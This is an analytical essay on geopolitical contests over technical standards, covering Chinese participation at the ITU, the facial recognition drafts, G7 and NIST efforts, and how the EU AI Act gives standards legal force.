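Sheehan and Feldgoise, who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that American policymakers have misunderstood how standards bodies work. Anyone trying to impose a bad standard must first get it through a committee that works by consensus, and must then persuade companies to use it, because most international standards are voluntary. Companies will generally build something else if a standard is no use to them, and many already ignore the ITU-T's standards.

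To gauge how often Chinese participants break the rules, Sheehan and Feldgoise read submissions to a government inquiry from fifteen American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the concern existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an excessive response from Washington. They also relied on private conversations with standards professionals, who called manipulation the exception. Both sides of this argument therefore rely on unnamed insiders, and the written submissions make Sheehan and Feldgoise's case only modestly stronger than the other side's.

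Sheehan and Feldgoise share Taylor's low opinion of the ITU-T. They accept that its procedures are weak, that politics can drive its decisions and that bloc voting tends to happen in bodies whose members are governments. Taylor and her co-authors fear that a bad ITU standard will spread, but Sheehan and Feldgoise expect the industry to ignore it, so they think these flaws matter less.

Companies cannot always ignore an ITU standard, however. Klotz points out that national laws often incorporate these standards, which makes them compulsory in those countries. Sheehan and Feldgoise themselves describe how China could disadvantage foreign firms by passing a domestic standard through the ITU-T and then requiring every company in its market to follow the "international" version. This is a more convincing account of how trade rules could help China than the claim that ITU approval makes bans on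 Chinese exports unlawful.

There is less evidence that China forces its standards on other countries. Hoffmann and colleagues write that contracts with foreign countries commonly require Chinese standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases apart from railways, and Chinese experts considered the many mutual recognition agreements to have "no substance". Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that other cases may have gone unreported.

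### Taylor's doubts about the campaign against Huawei

Taylor also criticised how Western governments responded to China. She told the MPs that Britain had spent two years "fetishising 5G and a single company" and neglecting other risks. She cited the recent attack on SolarWinds, a trusted American software supplier whose products gave hackers a way into sensitive government departments. She also thought that American sanctions would strengthen China's determination to make everything itself, and so hasten the outcome they were meant to prevent.

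Hoffmann, Bradshaw and Taylor had made a similar case in August 2019 in *Networks and Geopolitics*. They wrote that the Trump administration had mixed up security with trade disputes, strained alliances and obscured well-documented concerns about Huawei's security practices. But they also thought China was trying to build a 5G monopoly, and they noted that China and South Korea alone were steering much of the ITU's 5G work outside its radio sector.

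The 2019 paper also claimed that a state's choice of standards body reflects its ideology. It said that governments wanting more control over the internet prefer the ITU, while Western ones prefer industry-led bodies such as 3GPP. The 2021 counts fit this poorly, since Chinese companies held posts in nearly every 3GPP working group. Pollock and Taylor better describe China's approach as "horses for courses", in which it seeks posts at the ITU and 3GPP and sends more people to the IETF and ETSI.

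### Taylor's remedies and Webb's reply

Taylor told the MPs that Britain could not match China's investment alone and should work with like-minded countries on standards and manufacturing. Kevan Jones, a Labour MP, had asked her about the "D10", a proposed group of ten democracies. She saw opportunities for such partnerships but reminded him that the D10 did not exist, and that the Five Eyes alliance shares intelligence and is not a trading bloc.

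Pollock and Taylor later added two conditions. The first was that industry-led bodies should welcome more women, civil society groups and government officials, and that human rights specialists should give early warning of proposals that could harm people. The second was that governments should not take over, because Pollock and Taylor thought it would be counterproductive for democracies to run standards from the top down.

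William Webb thought that companies' working papers shape standards, and he wanted a joint effort across western Europe or more widely to give large companies the resources to do more. Klotz's data support him. The United States had 132 organisations contributing to the ITU's work, more than any other country, but fifteen South Korean organisations together wrote more papers than the American ones. Bringing in more participants will do little to balance China's influence unless they also write drafts.

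Human rights groups will seldom write specifications for optical cables, so wider participation would do little to solve the commercial problem. It would help more with the problem of values, because one informed objection can alert governments to a draft they would otherwise have let through. Taylor's and Webb's proposals therefore address different problems, and neither Taylor nor Webb said who would pay for them.

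Sheehan and Feldgoise also want more American participation and a systematic survey of how often manipulation happens. They warn that trying to exclude China could destroy the international system. Taylor did not propose excluding China either, and spoke to the MPs about finding a way of "co-existing" with a technological superpower that has different values.

### The G7 framework and the ITU elections

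Governments took up part of this programme within months. In March 2021 Chatham House and the British government held a workshop to help prepare a G7 declaration with an annex on digital standards. The G7's digital and technology ministers issued the declaration on 28 April, and G7 leaders endorsed it in June. The annex set out how the seven countries could share information and coordinate with companies and other groups, and the ministers said that industry should continue to lead.

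This was close to what Taylor wanted. In her column for World Politics Review, she welcomed the attention, though she found it incongruous to hear Boris Johnson talk about standards bodies. But the framework was a statement of intent and did not oblige any company to send engineers to a meeting, which Webb considered the essential step.

The ITU's leadership was a more visible concern for these governments. Houlin Zhao of China had been secretary-general since 2015, and critics objected to his open support for the Belt and Road Initiative. In September 2022 the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin won the election to succeed him, beating Rashid Ismailov, a Russian former Huawei executive, by 139 votes to 25. In The Record's report *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022), Taylor called Bogdan-Martin "a known quantity" who had earned deep respect at the ITU.

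The size of the victory is hard to interpret. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, the ballot was secret and few delegates explained their votes. They may have preferred the Western model of internet governance, the better-known candidate, or any candidate but Russia's. China had no candidate for the post, so the vote did not directly test support for China.

In November 2026 the ITU's members met in Doha and gave Doreen Bogdan-Martin a second term as secretary-general. She ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Japan's Seizo Onoe will head the standardisation sector. China won seats on the ITU's Council and on the board that interprets its radio rules, while Russia won no seat on either. Alexander, a former American official, writes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that democracies now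 control the leadership, although the new deputy secretary-general comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. Alexander also thinks that open conflict over internet governance is fading.

Pollock and Taylor counted Zhao's position as ITU secretary-general as a sign of Chinese influence, and by that measure China has lost influence. But Klotz argues that daily technical work affects the content of standards more than the secretary-general does. Events during Zhao's term support this argument. Study Group 13 refused New IP, and a year later British delegates delayed the Chinese-led blockchain draft.

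## Whether AI standards follow the same pattern

Taylor has written much less about AI standards than about internet protocols. In 2021 Pollock and Taylor listed AI among the subjects of three ITU study groups that each had at least two Chinese vice-chairs, but they did not discuss any draft on AI. Her fullest work on the subject is *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, December 2021), on which she was the third of four authors. The paper examines how the EU's draft AI law would use standards and mentions China only briefly.

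Taylor's later record on AI standards is thin. Chatham House lists the UK's AI and quantum standards strategy among the subjects on which her team advises government, and Oxford Information Labs has publicised a talk between Taylor and the broadcaster Mariella Frostrup about the EU law and standards. But when she described geopolitical activity in standards bodies to auDA in October 2023, her examples were internet names and addresses. Applying the New IP argument to AI therefore mostly means extending it beyond what she and her co-authors wrote.

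### Facial recognition at the ITU

The closest parallel to New IP in AI also began at the ITU in 2019. By the end of that year, the equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition or other kinds of surveillance. The Financial Times obtained leaked documents that December. According to the South China Morning Post's summary of the leak, *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, the facial recognition drafts required systems to store people's features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database. Police could use such a system to compare a national "fugitive library" with the local population, and employers could use it to check staff attendance.

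*The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) follows one of these drafts in detail. China Telecom submitted it to Study Group 16, which deals with multimedia. The draft's examples included hotel registration, airport checks and tracking a person who often appeared in the same parts of a shopping mall. A system built to the standard would match one face against another, one face against a library, or every face in one library against every face in another.

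Human rights lawyers said the proposals went beyond technical specification into policy. Critics, mainly from European countries, feared discrimination and complained that China Telecom's text did not clearly forbid the sale of biometric data. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) reported that business competitors, who had a commercial reason to object, were also concerned. Some critics suspected China Telecom of choosing a multimedia group to avoid attention, but Teleanu's interviewees pointed out that the group had worked on video surveillance for years. Teleanu tried to interview Chinese participants but could not, so the account lacks their side.

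Several governments argued that a text with such clear policy implications did not belong on the ITU's fast track. In June 2020 the ITU confirmed the text's move to the slower traditional procedure, and in April 2021, after several rounds of argument, the study group dropped it.

Some less famous drafts were approved. Teleanu counted 33 surveillance-related items on the agendas of ITU-T study groups in the 2017–2020 period, all led by editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021 the groups had approved 15, stopped two and were still working on 16. One standard from 2019 describes how a user could take a picture of a "target person" and search large amounts of video by face, clothing or build. Another from the same year lists face identification as an optional feature. These approvals support Taylor's worry about unnoticed standards better than the rejected draft does, although they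 do not show that anybody built a system using the standards.

Some objectors wanted ISO and IEC, rather than the ITU, to handle facial recognition. A joint committee of those two bodies had already adopted more than 100 biometric standards, some of which could also serve surveillance systems, so moving the work there would not have settled the human rights objections. Brookings (2022) called Chinese companies the "lone proposers" of facial recognition standards at the ITU, which fits Taylor's point that Western companies had left room for them there.

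It is harder to show that ITU approval would have spread the technology. The South China Morning Post reported that African countries often follow ITU standards because they lack the resources to write their own. It also cited a September 2019 Carnegie Endowment report that found Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries. A standard might have helped these companies sell more or a government defend its purchase, but their sales did not depend on one.

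### Where the work happens now

NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards, says in its presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) that "much of the action" for AI standards in general is in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The committee is also working on methods for testing AI and a common format for reporting incidents.

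The other main bodies have narrower roles. Only three European organisations can write the "harmonised standards" that carry special weight under the EU's AI Act.

| Body | Main work on AI | Can write EU harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Terms, management, data, testing and risk | No, but European bodies can adopt its standards |
| ITU-T | AI in telecoms networks, video surveillance | No |
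| IEEE | Ethics and human rights, in its 7000 series | No |
| CEN and CENELEC, through their joint committee JTC 21 | Requirements for high-risk AI | Yes |
| ETSI | Security of AI | Yes |

The ITU wants a larger role in AI standards. Its report *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes a keynote in which Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution said that the ITU, ISO and IEC had a critical role in frameworks for transparency and accountability. But most of the ITU-T work that McFadden and colleagues described in 2021 treated AI as a tool for running telecoms networks, so a country that dominated the ITU-T study groups would have little control over how a bank or hospital tests its AI.

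The American government has become more openly political about AI standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told officials to use standards bodies to promote approaches to AI that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST still describes the American approach as voluntary and led by industry, but it also lists "American dominance in AI innovation" among its aims. It has asked people in the field to form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work". Taylor shares the concern about authoritarian influence but did not argue for the dominance of any one country.

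NIST is also writing more of the early text of standards itself. In its "zero drafts" project, it picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft for comment, and submits the text to a standards body through the usual channels. The original list had four topics, including testing and the documentation of datasets and models, and by March 2026 NIST was working on two of them. The project is a small version of the paper-writing effort that William Webb recommended to British MPs.

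Chinese analysts see the American effort much as Taylor sees China's. The Biden administration published a national standards strategy for emerging technologies in May 2023, and researchers at a Chinese government think tank called it a "high-intensity government intervention model". Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, who report this in *Strategic technology competition revisited* (2025), also complain that Western commentators exaggerate the power of the Chinese state and overlook how much other governments now intervene.

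### Whether AI needs a shared protocol

McFadden and colleagues explain the value of standards by contrasting the internet with plug sockets. The internet's protocols let two very different networks exchange data. Plug sockets developed separately in different countries, and replacing them all with a single design would now cost far too much, so travellers carry adapters.

AI mostly resembles neither. A Spanish hospital and a Korean hospital can use different models to read scans, even if the developers tested them by different methods, because the models never need to communicate. Different standards would make developers repeat tests and paperwork, and would make the models harder to compare, but they would not cut the hospitals off from each other, as incompatible internet protocols could. The fear of a splinternet therefore does not apply to most AI standards.

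The standards also differ in purpose. NIST notes that AI standards tend to lag behind the technology and to address social as well as technical questions. Many define terms, set rules for governance or specify how to measure a system's performance. A company can usually change how it documents or tests a model without rebuilding the network the model runs on, so an early mistake in these standards should be easier to correct than one in an internet protocol.

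AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are an exception. If one company's agent has to order goods from another's, both need a common format for the request. That format could also determine what the agents reveal about the people they act for, which is similar to Taylor's concern about New IP. But NIST points out that developers sometimes create these protocols outside formal standards bodies, so filling more seats at the ITU would give neither China nor the West much control over those protocols.

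### How the EU gives standards legal force

Networks use the Internet Protocol without a law requiring it, because they can't reach the rest of the internet otherwise. Most AI standards offer no such incentive, so they matter more when a government or large customer asks for them. The EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan.

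The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is legally voluntary, but companies that want to sell in the EU have a strong incentive to do so, because it is usually cheaper than proving compliance another way and sometimes lets them assess their own products without an outside examiner.

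CEN and CENELEC often adopt international standards under agreements with ISO and IEC. According to a figure cited by McFadden and colleagues, 44% of the standards in the Official Journal have an international basis. A Chinese proposal that succeeded in SC 42 could therefore reach European law, but only after the European bodies and the Commission had examined it. That is a much more specific route to influence than ITU approval offered New IP.

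European law also contains a safeguard, which in the draft let the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards were missing or inadequate. McFadden, Taylor and their colleagues drew on the lesson of New IP to suggest that the EU could use this power to set aside an international standard that failed to protect human rights. Their argument repeats the overstated claim that trade rules protect ITU and ISO standards from bans, but the safeguard would be useful even without that claim. They also warned that the Commission might use the power to bypass experts and impose its own preferences.

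The draft law's stated aim was to "shape global norms and standards" in keeping with European values and interests. In a paper written with Taylor, McFadden and colleagues feared that the law could reverse the usual relationship with ISO and IEC, with European bodies leading from a "top-down political perspective". A Western authority was using standards to spread its values, so this case does not fit well into a contest between open Western bodies and a controlling Chinese state.

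McFadden and colleagues were right about the practical difficulties. They found that ETSI, SC 42 and CEN-CENELEC together had published only nine AI standards in 2019 and 2020, and that the European bodies lacked the experts and secure funding for their plans. The Commission later had to propose delaying the law. For AI in products already covered by safety rules, it suggested that the duties begin twelve months after standards or other compliance tools became available, and by August 2028 at the latest, according to Skadden (2026). The final amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

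### Who takes part

Huawei also takes part in the European system. In 2018 it helped found ETSI's group on AI security alongside BT, Telefónica, a smaller firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. McFadden and colleagues, who do not treat this as infiltration, use it to argue that the EU should judge standards bodies by fair representation and respect for human rights, and give less weight to where a body is based.

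Chinese leadership of a committee does not necessarily give China control of it either. At ISO, a representative of a Chinese automotive research centre led the working group on test scenarios for self-driving vehicles. The centre brought together researchers and companies, including Huawei, to prepare the group's first draft and respond to comments. Teleanu found no sign that China had used the leading post to push the draft unfairly, though this is evidence from only one committee.

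Nora von Ingersleben-Seip found a similar pattern in *Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence Standard Setting* (2023). American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the difference to who belongs to an organisation, what it is trying to settle and what members stand to gain or lose by agreeing. The empirical analysis was preliminary, but its findings fit the contrast between the self-driving vehicle group and the facial recognition dispute.

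The line between technical and ethical standards is not always clear. Including race in a database's list of facial features is an ethical choice, even though the list looks technical to an engineer. SC 42 also writes standards on ethics and society, so governments cannot keep arguments about these subjects out of technical committees.

The people best placed to notice such choices are often absent from standard-setting. McFadden and colleagues examined 138 responses to an EU consultation on standards and found few from non-governmental organisations and none from human rights groups. They wrote that engineers tend to argue for their employers' interests even when they are supposed to set those interests aside. In *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* (University of Birmingham, 2025), Karen Yeung also called for a more open and publicly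 accountable process, and named JTC 21's work on high-risk AI as an example of where it was needed.

Some organisations have tried to bring human rights specialists and engineers together. Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* describes a meeting organised by the ITU, the UN human rights office and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. Speakers discussed training and the IEEE's ethical standards. Such meetings can introduce the two groups, but a human rights specialist still needs time and money to follow a draft for the three years that ISO says a standard usually takes.

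### China's strategy outside the committees

China's AI policy gives companies a larger role than Taylor's account of a patient state strategy might suggest. Junhua Zhu, in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (2024), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls the policy "enterprise-led and state-guided". The state helps start the work, supports companies as it develops and supervises them later. The government therefore has considerable influence, but officials do not necessarily design each standard.

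A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that China was relying more on companies and open-source AI to spread its technology. Developers can download and adapt open models, and a widely used model can become a *de facto* standard, which people follow because others already use it. American export controls encouraged this approach by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Restrictions in Western markets also made it harder for Chinese companies to sell there, and international standards bodies had become more sceptical of Chinese proposals.

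The Chinese government has directed more of its diplomacy towards developing countries, through the Belt and Road Initiative and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Zhu and colleagues cite its 2025 Action Plan for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance as an example. They also think that the second Trump administration's trade policies and its retreat from international rules could make other countries more willing to work with China.

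In 2025 they judged that weaknesses in China's basic AI research still limited its companies' ability to set *de facto* standards beyond particular applications. Releasing a model openly also limits the control a company gains, because developers can modify the model or replace it with another. Switching becomes harder once a business has built its software and staff training around one family of models. Taylor's main remedy, broader participation in standards bodies, would do little to reduce this dependence, because people can download a model without any committee's approval.
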